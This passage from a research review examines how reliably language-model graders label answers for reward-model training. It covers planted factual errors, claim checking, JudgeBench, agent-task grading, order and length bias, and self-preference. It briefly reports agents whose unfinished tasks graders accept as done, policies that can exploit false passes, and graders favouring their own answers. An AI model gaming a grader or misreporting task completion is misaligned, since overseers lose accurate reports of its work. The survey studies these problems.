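Sometimes GPT-4-Turbo mentioned the error in its explanation but did not change the score. These cases were too rare to account for the results. Counting them as catches would have lowered the share of factual errors missed from 54% to 50%.

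In the pair format, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the factually wrong answer in both orders in only 2 of 483 cases. In the other cases where it missed the error, it called both answers correct or changed its verdict with the order. A developer who grades each pair in both orders and drops inconsistent pairs would therefore get few reversed labels, but would lose many of the pairs that would train a reward model on factual accuracy.

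Answers altered to add incorrect assumptions about what the user wanted were an exception. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the altered answer in both presentation orders in 65 of 81 cases, perhaps because the additions looked thorough. Such labels would train a reward model to favour the worse answer.

### One correct answer at five levels

FBI tests whether a grader notices an error, but a reward model also needs labels that rank a slightly wrong answer above a very wrong one. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested this at EURECOM, a French research institute. They first published the experiments in 2025. Their method turns one correct answer into five versions, from A0, which is correct, to A4, which has the most errors:

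1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer to make A0.
2. A parser marks the details that carry facts, such as dates, quantities and descriptions.
3. The program drops every detail that shares a word with the question, so that the edits don't change the subject.
4. A language model ranks the remaining details by importance, and the program keeps the top share, for example 80%.
5. The program divides these details into four groups, each with a mixture of more and less important ones.
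6. A language model replaces the details in one group with plausible but wrong ones, which gives A1. It then changes a second group in A1 to make A2, and continues in this way up to A4.

The paper's example question is "Who did the United States win its independence from?" The correct answer is a short passage about Independence Day.

| Level | What changes | Former rulers |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing: the federal holiday celebrates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776, two days after Congress voted for independence | British |
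| A1 | July 4 becomes August 5 | British |
| A2 | 1776 becomes 1781, and the vote took place "several days" earlier | British |
| A3 | The holiday becomes an unofficial event, the adoption becomes a proposal, and the vote moves to August 2 | British |
| A4 | The country's name becomes the "United States of the Colonies" | Spanish |

Versions A1 to A3 still answer the question correctly, but each contains more false details than the last. A grader that judges only whether the question is answered correctly could reasonably give them the same grade as A0.

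To check the quality of the errors, the team had a human expert write versions A0 to A4 for 20 questions. Two evaluators compared each with the program's version, without knowing which was which, and either chose the one that better fitted the intended level or accepted or rejected both. For A1 to A4, 82.5% of the 80 comparisons were ties, and the two evaluators preferred opposite versions in only two. Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that the program's errors are no worse than an expert's.

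That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The evaluators agreed in 41 of the 80 comparisons (51%), when chance would produce 45% agreement, so kappa was only 0.113. They may have declared many ties because they found the task hard, not because the two versions were equally good.

For the main experiment, the team applied the method to 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers mostly from Wikipedia. This gave 500 answers. Six open models graded each answer directly, from 1 to 5, using written criteria and a reference answer. The team compared these grades with scores from methods that split each answer into claims and check them one by one.

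The main measure was Kendall's correlation, which takes every pair of answers and checks whether the scores put them in the intended order. With ties left out, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where C is the number of pairs in which the answer with more errors has the higher score, and D is the number in which it has the lower score. A perfect grader therefore gets −1. A value of −0.70 means that 85% of the untied pairs are in the right order, and −0.95 means that 97.5% are. The table also gives the Pearson correlation, which is closer to −1 the more evenly the score falls from level to level.

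| Method | Model | Kendall | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.70 | −0.62 |
| Direct grading | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.72 | −0.63 |
| Direct grading | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| Direct grading | Gemma 3 4B | −0.79 | −0.63 |
| Direct grading | Phi-4 14B | −0.81 | −0.74 |
| Direct grading | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 | −0.74 |
| Claim checking | Llama 3.3 70B with a classifier | −0.94 | −0.83 |
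| Claim checking | GPT-4o mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Claim checking | Gemma 3 12B with a classifier | −0.96 | −0.82 |

Prometheus 2, a later version of the grader that Kim, Shin and colleagues trained on answers written for each score, came last. Even the best direct grader did clearly worse than all three methods that check claims.

The true gap may be wider, because ties can make a grader look more accurate than it is. Suppose a grader gives A0 to A4 the grades 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2. Two of the ten pairs are tied, but the other eight are in the right order, so the formula above still gives a perfect −1. *Granuscore* (2026) warns about this effect in another test, where GPT-4.1 mini often gave several answers the same level. Direct graders with only five grades to choose from are especially likely to produce ties.

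### Checking one claim at a time

The GPT-4o mini result comes from RAGAS, a software package for testing systems that answer questions from documents. Its factual correctness score works as follows. A language model splits the answer and the reference answer into short claims, each stating one fact. It then checks which of the answer's claims the reference supports, which gives the precision P, and which of the reference's claims the answer supports, which gives the recall R. The score is

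$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Answer A, the reference for the penicillin question, makes three claims: that Fleming discovered penicillin, that he did so in 1928, and that he was working at St Mary's Hospital in London. Answer B gets two of the three right, so its precision, recall and F₁ are all 0.67. Answer C gets none right and scores 0.

The two other methods in the table use a language model only to split the text. A small classifier then decides whether one statement follows from another, which takes less compute.

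Claim checking probably orders errors better because each false detail lowers the score, even if the rest of the answer is good. A direct grader forms one overall impression and can pass an answer because the gist is right. *FACTWASH* (2026) gives a clear example of this problem. Graders read notes that an AI system had stored and decided whether each would mislead a later reader. On real notes, direct grading missed 14 of the 20 that a human had flagged. In explaining these verdicts, the graders praised the notes for keeping the "core fact". Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

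Claim checking also gives a finer score. Under the EURECOM criteria, a mostly correct answer with some inaccuracies gets a 3 and one with multiple inaccuracies gets a 2, so answers at two neighbouring levels can easily get the same grade. The RAGAS score fell steadily from 1 at A0 to about 0.2 at A4, roughly matching the share of details the program had left unchanged.

Differences between the models can't explain all of claim checking's advantage, because Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.86 as a direct grader and −0.94 when it only split the text for the classifier. But the test suits claim checking unusually well, since each level is defined by the number of altered details, which is what claim checking counts. Claim checking gives a wrong month as much weight as a wrong country, so a version of the Independence Day passage that changed only "British" to "Spanish" would get a high score despite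 failing to answer the question.

The EURECOM results have other limits as a guide to synthetic labels:

- **The graders were small or old.** The largest direct grader had 70 billion parameters, and the team did not systematically test models that reason at length before answering.
- **Every grader had a reference answer.** Without one, a grader has to rely on what it remembers or can look up. Claim checking also measures agreement with the reference, not truth, so answer D from the penicillin example would score 0 although everything in it is true.
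- **Some edits left the core fact alone.** To the question of who breaks a tie in the US Senate, even A4 gives the vice president. The errors are in the legal citation, the dates and the number of votes.
- **Some edits gave themselves away.** In a passage about the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", the program changed the composer from Stephen Foster to Henry Bishop, but the next sentence still said that Foster composed it. A grader could spot the contradiction without knowing who wrote the song.

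The reliability of claim checking also depends on which model does it. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), graders checked claims in chess commentary using chess software. GPT-5.4 accepted some false claims that a Gemini grader rejected. The software had returned the correct evidence, but GPT-5.4 had chosen the wrong check or misread the result.

Where a program can do the checking, using one is much safer than relying on a language model. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted faults in research claims that a program could test against recorded data. The program found all 553 faults. A language model with the same evidence found 61.8%, and one with a calculator found 57.7%. The second figure is lower because the model with the calculator did not complete some cases that the other did. On the cases both completed, the model with the calculator found slightly more faults, 318 of 484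 against 307. The faults came from only two papers and one engineering tool, and few chatbot answers can be tested this way.

### Newer graders

FBI's miss rates probably overstate how often today's best graders miss factual errors, since Norman and colleagues found that newer models are much better at recognising correct answers. The planted-error tests from 2026 mostly cover specialised tasks in which the grader has documents or a checklist, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would miss a wrong date that it has to check from memory.

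With such help, graders catch most errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted 416 faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. Six graders caught 84% of the faults on average, and a majority vote caught 87%. A program with fixed rules caught 71%, including some that the majority vote missed, and the two together caught 97%.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, graded short science answers against checklists of ten elements. It misjudged 4.72% of the elements, usually by accepting one it should have rejected. The test was deliberately hard, because graders from the same family had made almost no errors on an easier version.

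Graders still often miss omitted information, as they did in FBI. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) removed facts from clinical notes and found that its best set-ups detected only 24.6% to 36.9% of the omissions. In an earlier study, doctors working without the source document caught about a quarter to a third of omissions.

Graders can also rely too heavily on the documents they are given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) planted out-of-date clauses in answers and gave graders the texts and a record to check them against. When the record had gaps, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude missed errors that they had caught from the texts alone. They caught most of these errors again when they were warned that the record was incomplete or when it was given less authority. However, they also went back to flagging correct answers as wrong, so they seem to have switched from relying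 on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other. The test had only 24 pairs for each condition. A faulty reference answer could mislead a grader in the same way, although *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that incomplete references mostly make graders too strict.

A model may also avoid an error without reporting it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models wrote court rulings after reading a lawyer's argument that contained a planted error. Only 2.9% of the rulings adopted the error, but with ordinary instructions, only 9% named and corrected it. That share rose to 25% when the prompt spelled out the judge's duty. Claude Opus 5 went from 53% to 84%, and Sol, an OpenAI model, went from 1% to 28%. Writing a ruling differs from grading, but the result suggests developers should explicitly tell a grader to look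 for factual errors and lower the grade for each one.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones models make naturally. The clinical-notes study tested the same grader on errors that its researchers had constructed and errors that physicians had curated. The grader scored 0.939 on the constructed errors and 0.827 on the curated ones, on a measure of how well it separated wrong notes from correct ones. It is also difficult to make planted errors subtler. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), GPT-4o wrote flawed answers, rated how subtle each flaw was, and wrote a new version if the rating was too low. After up to three more attempts, 20.6% of the flaws were still too obvious by GPT-4o's own rating. That rating also barely predicted which flaws the seven graders would miss, with a correlation of −0.115.

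Planted errors can still help a developer choose between graders if the errors suit the task. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) automatically generated tests for one specific quality, whether a text is faithful to its source. These tests ranked 11 graders in a similar order to a benchmark with human labels (Spearman correlation 0.852). The correlation was only 0.100 for tests from an existing generator.

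## Grading answers whose correctness is known

Planted errors only imitate the mistakes that models make on their own. To test graders on real mistakes, researchers have a model answer questions that have a verified answer, such as exam questions. They mark the model's answers against the answer key, then give a grader the answers but not the key and count how many wrong answers it accepts.

A grader could accept answer B from the penicillin example for several reasons. It may not have learned the year of Fleming's discovery. It may have learned the same error as the model that wrote B, and would then prefer B to the correct answer A. Or it may have learned the correct year but not check B against it, because B is clear and confident. A reference answer should help a grader that lacks the fact, but may do little for one that responds mainly to good writing.

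### How many accepted answers are wrong

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts. A developer who trains on the accepted answers also needs to know what share of them are wrong, which depends on how many of the graded answers were right.

Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are right, and that the grader accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so a third of the 54 accepted answers are wrong. In general, the share is

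$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

where p is the share of answers that are right, t is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f is the false-pass rate. The table keeps t at 90% and varies the other two.

| Right answers | Wrong among accepted, if f is 30% | Wrong among accepted, if f is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 40% | 33% | 45% |
| 20% | 57% | 69% |
| 10% | 75% | 83% |

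The same grader can therefore produce fairly accurate labels on easy questions and mostly false ones on hard questions. In practice, the false-pass rate probably also rises with difficulty, because questions that are hard for the policy are often hard for the grader.

The developer might instead pair each accepted answer with a rejected one. In the example with 40 right answers, the grader rejects 4 right answers and 42 wrong ones. If all questions are equally hard and the developer pairs the answers at random, 61% of the pairs rank a right answer above a wrong one and only 3% do the reverse. But in 30% of the pairs both answers are wrong, and one of them is still rewarded. A check for reversed labels would find few problems in this dataset.

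Developers can correct the overall error rate without knowing which labels are wrong. The method comes from medical testing, and Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build on it. Let θ be the true share of wrong answers, c the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects, and b the share of right answers that it rejects. The grader then rejects a share

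$$q = b + (c - b)\theta$$

of all answers. In the example q is 0.46, b is 0.10 and c is 0.70, so θ is 0.36/0.60, or 60%, as it should be.

This requires good estimates of b and c, which have to come from human-checked answers. If an expert checks 50 answers and finds 30 wrong, 9 of which the grader accepted, the estimated false-pass rate is 30%, but the true rate could easily be between 13% and 47%. The share of wrong answers among the accepted ones could then be between 18% and 44%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues reduce this uncertainty somewhat by estimating all three quantities together and keeping the two error rates within a range that fits the checked sample. However, the correction fixes only the average. The developer still doesn't know which 18 of the 54 accepted answers are wrong, and a reward model learns from the individual labels.

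### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often graders choose a right answer over a wrong one. The team took difficult questions with known answers from tests of college-level knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and programming. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. This produced 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

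Both answers in a pair come from GPT-4o, so they have a similar style, and the wrong one contains a mistake the model made without being told to. The labels come from answer keys and test programs, which makes them more trustworthy than those in the factual part of RewardBench 2, where language models decided which answers were accurate. GPT-4o mini also checked the marking, and the team dropped answers where it disagreed with the program. These disagreements usually arose because the program had rejected a right answer for its format.

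Each grader judged every pair in both orders. It got credit if it chose the right answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time.

| Grader | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
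| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 80.9% |

A grader that guessed at random each time would score 25%, because it would have to be right in both orders. Tan and colleagues put random guessing at 50%, so their description of GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing is too harsh. GPT-4o still did poorly, and a developer who used it on such questions would have had to discard many inconsistent pairs.

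The two rows for o3-mini are the most relevant to factual labels. More reasoning raised the model's score by 20 points on logic questions but by less than 5 on knowledge questions, so it evidently does little to help a grader that doesn't know the relevant fact.

Newer models score much higher than these. The kappas that Norman and colleagues reported for the same benchmark in 2026 correspond to about 94% of pairs judged correctly for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80% for GPT-5.4, with limited reasoning. Their kappa for GPT-4o corresponds to 65%, so they evidently scored the pairs more generously than Tan and colleagues did, but that difference is far too small to explain the improvement. Some of the improvement may come from newer models having seen the questions in training, since the sources are public.

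Reward models also did well for their size. One based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% as a grader. Tan and colleagues conclude that a weak model can learn to judge a stronger one. But part of the 21-point lead comes from the scoring rule. A reward model scores each answer separately, so changing the order of the answers can't change its verdict, and it would get 50% by guessing.

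### Judging an answer and knowing the answer

Tan and colleagues tested the expectation that checking an answer is easier than finding it by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the answer pairs. Three models did about equally well at both tasks. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 57.7% and 56.9%. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro was clearly better at judging, with 40.3% of the questions solved and 47.1% of the pairs judged correctly.

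The overall figures average over large differences between subjects. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, but they solved programming problems more often than they picked the working program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the programming problems but picked the working program in only 64% of the pairs. This may be because a mistake in a calculation can be seen on the page, whereas a bug often shows up only when the program runs.

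A model can solve and judge similar numbers of questions correctly without failing on the same ones. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared the two abilities question by question. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult business and finance questions with full answers. Experts judged whether 1,200 answers from various language models were correct, on these questions and on a hard part of MT-Bench. Without a reference answer, language-model graders agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves.

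A grader's average accuracy can hide poor performance on questions it can't answer itself. Suppose a grader can answer 80% of the questions in a test. It judges answers to those questions correctly 95% of the time, but answers to the rest only 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 87%, which looks good enough to use. But its labels are nearly worthless on the remaining fifth of the questions, which are probably the ones where the policy most needs correcting.

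Models are particularly poor at grading their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a grader fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while the scores of the other four graders they tested fell by only 1 to 7 points. Some drop was inevitable because the team had selected questions that Claude answered inconsistently, and the result could have happened without Claude preferring its own writing. It matters because developers often grade a policy's answers with a model from the same family, which is likely to have learned the same false facts.

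### What a reference answer can fix

Krumdick and colleagues found that giving graders reference answers written by experts largely solved the problem. When the reference answer is "1928", the grader only has to detect that B gives a different year. *AgentJudgeBench* contains 3,808 tasks in which a model has to call software tools in the right order. Without the correct solution, every grader, regardless of its size, was right on 77% to 82% of the hard tasks.

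Some developers have the grader write its own reference answer first. GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench when prompted only for a verdict and 56.6% when prompted to answer the question before judging. But writing a reference doesn't give the grader any facts it lacks. If its reference says that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938, it will mark the correct answer, 1928, as wrong.

A wrong reference can therefore do more damage than no reference. A grader that can't identify the correct date might call A and B a tie, but one that relies on a reference with the wrong date will prefer B. The benefit that Krumdick and colleagues report depends on expert-written references, and hiring experts brings back some of the cost that synthetic labels were supposed to save.

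Answers about simple facts are the easiest to grade, but weak graders do poorly even on these. *Judging the Judges* (2024) tested nine graders on answers to trivia questions, where people agreed with each other 96% of the time. Only GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B came close to the human verdicts, and both agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

### The Polish appeal-board exam

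A correct reference doesn't help much if the grader can't apply it. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes about public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it have to write a ruling on a set of facts. Examiners mark it out of 100, and candidates need 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam, including Bielik, a Polish open model. The official committee marked the models' rulings, and then GPT-4o marked them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

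| Author of the ruling | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of the law (of 30), committee | Use of the law (of 30), GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o scored all three rulings far above the pass mark, but none came close to passing with the committee. The two graders differed most on substance. The committee gave no model any points for its use of legal provisions, partly because the rulings cited articles that don't exist or don't apply. It gave 4 to 8 of 30 points for the analysis of the facts, while GPT-4o gave 25 to 27.

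The committee and GPT-4o were much closer on language. The committee gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 7 of 10 points and Bielik 3, while GPT-4o gave each of them 8. The examiners said the ruling by GPT-4.1 looked genuine at first, and they noticed the faulty reasoning only when they read it closely. GPT-4o may have relied on that first impression. It may also have been unable to tell whether a long legal argument matched the analysis in its prompt, which is much harder than comparing two dates.

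The exam also shows how grades differ from rankings. GPT-4o reversed the order of the top two rulings but correctly put Bielik's last, so two of the three pairs would be labeled correctly. But a developer who accepted every ruling graded above 50 would wrongly pass all three. This is one case with three rulings and a grader from 2024, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

### Computer tasks that only look finished

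*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives much better evidence on frequency. The team collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each recording as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents succeeded in 43% of the runs. The team then tested 27 models as graders, giving them the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots.

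Every grader's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as complete. False passes outnumbered false rejections by three to one across all graders, and by about two to one among the strongest.

Sun and colleagues think that graders accept the agent's own account as true. When they removed the text and left only the screenshots, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changing the number or choice of screenshots changed only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than running the same grader twice with some randomness. This shows that graders depend on the text, but it is weaker evidence that they accept the agent's claims as true, because the text also lists what the agent did. Removing only the agent's reasoning changed 11.6% of the verdicts.

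The team trained a small grader, Qwen3.5-9B, to be less lenient. They first trained it to imitate about 97,000 written verdicts from stronger models, then used reinforcement learning on failed runs that looked like successes. The table compares it with its untrained version and with the most accurate of the 27 graders. A separate hard set has 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human labellers disagreed, and only 30% of the 284 are successes. The last column applies the formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

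| Grader | Runs | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | All | 98.9% | 40.1% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | All | 86.6% | 14.0% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All | 91.1% | 11.1% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | Hard | 97.7% | 85.9% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | Hard | 66.3% | 42.4% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hard | 69.8% | 30.3% | 50% |

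Training cut the false-pass rate by about two thirds on the full set and by half on the hard set. But 60% of the hard runs the trained grader accepted were still failures. This was only a little less than before training, because the grader had also begun to reject a third of the real successes. Even with Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, about half of the accepted hard runs were failures. The hard set is deliberately extreme, but an agent learning difficult tasks will also fail most of the time.

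Some of the grader's improvement came from stricter standards rather than better judgement. Its judgement did improve on the full set, where the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected rose from 79.4% to 86.3%. But on three benchmarks from other groups, Sun and colleagues report that this average stayed roughly flat while the grader caught more failures. A stricter grader may still be better for training, because a policy can learn to exploit false passes. Grading the full set with it costs an estimated $1.36, compared with about $100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

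### Panels of graders

A panel of graders can't correct mistakes that all its members share, and even a modest number of shared mistakes can cancel most of the panel's benefit. The table takes the grader from the start of this section, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and adds two more with the same rates. In the middle column, the graders' errors are independent. In the last column, all three graders accept the same fifth of the wrong answers and err independently on the rest, with each grader still accepting 30% of wrong answers overall.

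| The developer accepts an answer if | Wrong among accepted, independent errors | Wrong among accepted, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One grader accepts it | 33% | 33% |
| At least two of three accept it | 25% | 27% |
| All three accept it | 5% | 29% |

Requiring all three graders to agree works very well when their errors are independent, but does almost nothing when they share a fifth of the wrong answers.

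Real graders share errors. In the OSReward tests, the best graders' verdicts agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.71. Accurate graders would often agree even if their errors were independent, but if each is right on about 89% of the runs, that would give a kappa of only about 0.6. A kappa of 0.71 implies that two graders are both wrong on nearly 4% of the runs, when chance would produce just over 1%. A majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best single grader, at several times the cost.

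Sun and colleagues also report that for 99% of the runs, at least one grader in the pool gave the correct verdict. They see this as a sign that the graders collectively have the necessary knowledge, if one could tell which grader to trust. However, a pool of two graders, one that accepted every run and one that rejected every run, would reach 100% on this measure. Because the actual pool contains both very lenient and very strict graders, the 99% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds.

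For its own training data, the team kept a run only if several strong graders gave nearly unanimous verdicts, which retained about 85% of the runs. This filter removes runs on which the graders disagree, and the trained model's results suggest that most of the remaining labels were right. But if all the graders mistook a failed run for a success, it would pass the filter and enter the training data with the wrong label.

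## Changes that should not alter a grade

A planted error makes an answer worse, so a good grader should lower its grade. Researchers also keep an answer's content fixed, alter something that has no bearing on its quality, and count how often the verdict changes. With the penicillin answers, they could swap the order of A and B, add blank lines to A, or say the same things in more words. Running such a test doesn't require knowing the right answer.

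Grades also vary when the same answer is graded again, because most graders generate text partly at random. A fair test therefore includes unaltered copies as a baseline. Random changes in grades only make the labels noisier, but if a grader always favours one kind of answer, the reward model learns to favour it too.

### Order of presentation

Feng and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. The grader's preference changed in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. These are small models, but the problem persists in later tests. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which uses answers that contain advertising, reports that preferences changed in an average of 31.4% of cases across eight graders, and in 24.4% for the most stable one.

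Some graders favour whichever answer comes first, and others favour whichever comes second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries, and its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. The same grader can also favour different positions on different tasks. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When its verdict changed with the order, it favoured the first text 97% of the time for readability and 3% for essays. A developer therefore can't measure the effect on one dataset and use that measurement to correct grades on another.

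Brocai and Becker argue that order effects do less damage than these figures suggest, because they occur mostly when two texts are about equally good. GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict in 96% of the readability pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, and in 66% of the closest ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the true reward gap is Δ, reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood by

$$\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta$$

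so reversing a close pair hardly affects the fitted ranking. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict in only 22% of the readability pairs, but its ranking matched the teachers' about as well as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which kept 78% (Spearman correlations of 0.68 and 0.69).

This argument is convincing for ranking essays but less so for facts. Answers A and B differ by one digit, so a grader that is unsure of the date will treat them as a close pair. But that pair is the only one that trains the reward model to prefer the right date.

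The usual remedy, as on MT-Bench, is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey, describes this as common practice for preference labels. A finer method averages the grader's probabilities over the two orders. Suppose that the grader prefers A over B by d on the log-odds scale, and that coming first adds b to an answer's log-odds. The grader then picks A with probability σ(d + b) when A comes first and σ(d − b) when A comes second. The average of the two is above 1/2 exactly when d is positive, so it shows which answer the grader prefers even when the order effect is much larger than the preference and the tie rule would record a tie.

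Averaging adds no new information, and the gains in accuracy are small. *LCES* (2025) marked student essays by comparing them in pairs. On one set of essays, Mistral 7B's verdicts changed with the order in 51.4% of pairs, and averaging raised its weighted kappa with human marks from 0.510 to 0.536. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.649 to 0.653 on another set, and GPT-4o mini's fell slightly on both.

Asking the grader to reason first doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, 2026), reasoning made verdicts more accurate but not always more stable. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer extreme order effects when graders answered without reasoning first.

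### Length and formatting

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking, even after the researchers controlled for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list.

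Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, because they can cover more. Ansari and colleagues cite a more telling experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), in which long medical answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions.

The best-known length correction comes from Dubois and colleagues (2024). They fit a regression that predicts the grader's preference from the difference in length and other factors, then calculate what the preference would be if the lengths were equal. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained policies on preference pairs from a coarse and a fine grading scale, and GPT-4o compared the policies' answers with those of a fixed opponent. The fine scale seemed to raise the win rate by 3.2 points for a Llama policy and 3.7 for a Qwen policy, but with the length correction the gains were only 1.4 and 1.7 points. Such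 a correction can go too far when an answer is longer because it includes a fact that the other one leaves out.

The main evidence on formatting comes from *Judge Reliability Harness*, a test suite that developers can run on their own graders. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built it at RAND, an American research organisation. A language model rewrites a sample of answers to change the layout, wording or length but not the meaning, and also writes versions that should receive the opposite verdict. People can review, edit or reject each rewrite before it goes to the grader.

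The researchers tested four graders on FORTRESS and HarmBench, which mostly call for yes-or-no verdicts on unsafe replies, and on PERSUADE, which contains school essays graded from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the verdict matched the expected label, averaged over the graders.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, graded repeatedly | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
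| Layout, average of three tests | 78.3% | 55.6% | 42.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter | 72.5% | not reported | 47.5% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

These tests check whether a grader gives the expected grade, so one that gives the same wrong grade every time fails them despite being perfectly stable. The effect of a change should therefore be measured against the first row, which covers the unaltered copies. On the essays, the graders matched the expected grade for only 37.5% of the unaltered copies, and changing the layout evidently did not lower that rate. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout disturbs graders more than wording does, except on FORTRESS, but only HarmBench shows this pattern when compared with the unaltered copies. Even that result is uncertain, because each benchmark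 had only 10 to 16 original answers.

The next table gives each grader's average over the tests. AgentHarm consists of records of AI agents at work, which the researchers edited to break or satisfy a rule.

| Grader | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.8% | 73.9% | 52.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 62.3% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 62.3% | 53.2% | 81.3% |
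| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 69.4% | 60.5% | 37.3% | 81.3% |

Llama 4 Maverick was the cheapest of the four models and did at least as well as the others on three of the benchmarks, so a high price does not guarantee stable grades. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations, while each of the others missed 2.

### A grader's own writing

Many graders favour their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that this preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own text. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they really are better. To separate the two explanations, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank that a grader gave its own answer with the ranks that the other seven graders gave the same answer:

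$$D = \text{average rank from the other graders} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

If the other graders rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, D is 2. D averaged 1.22 places and was positive for every grader.

| Grader | Own answer ranked higher by | Own answer scored higher by (scale 0 to 5) | Rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 places | 0.32 | 89.5% |
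| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 places | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 places | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 places | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 places | 0.64 | 30.2% |
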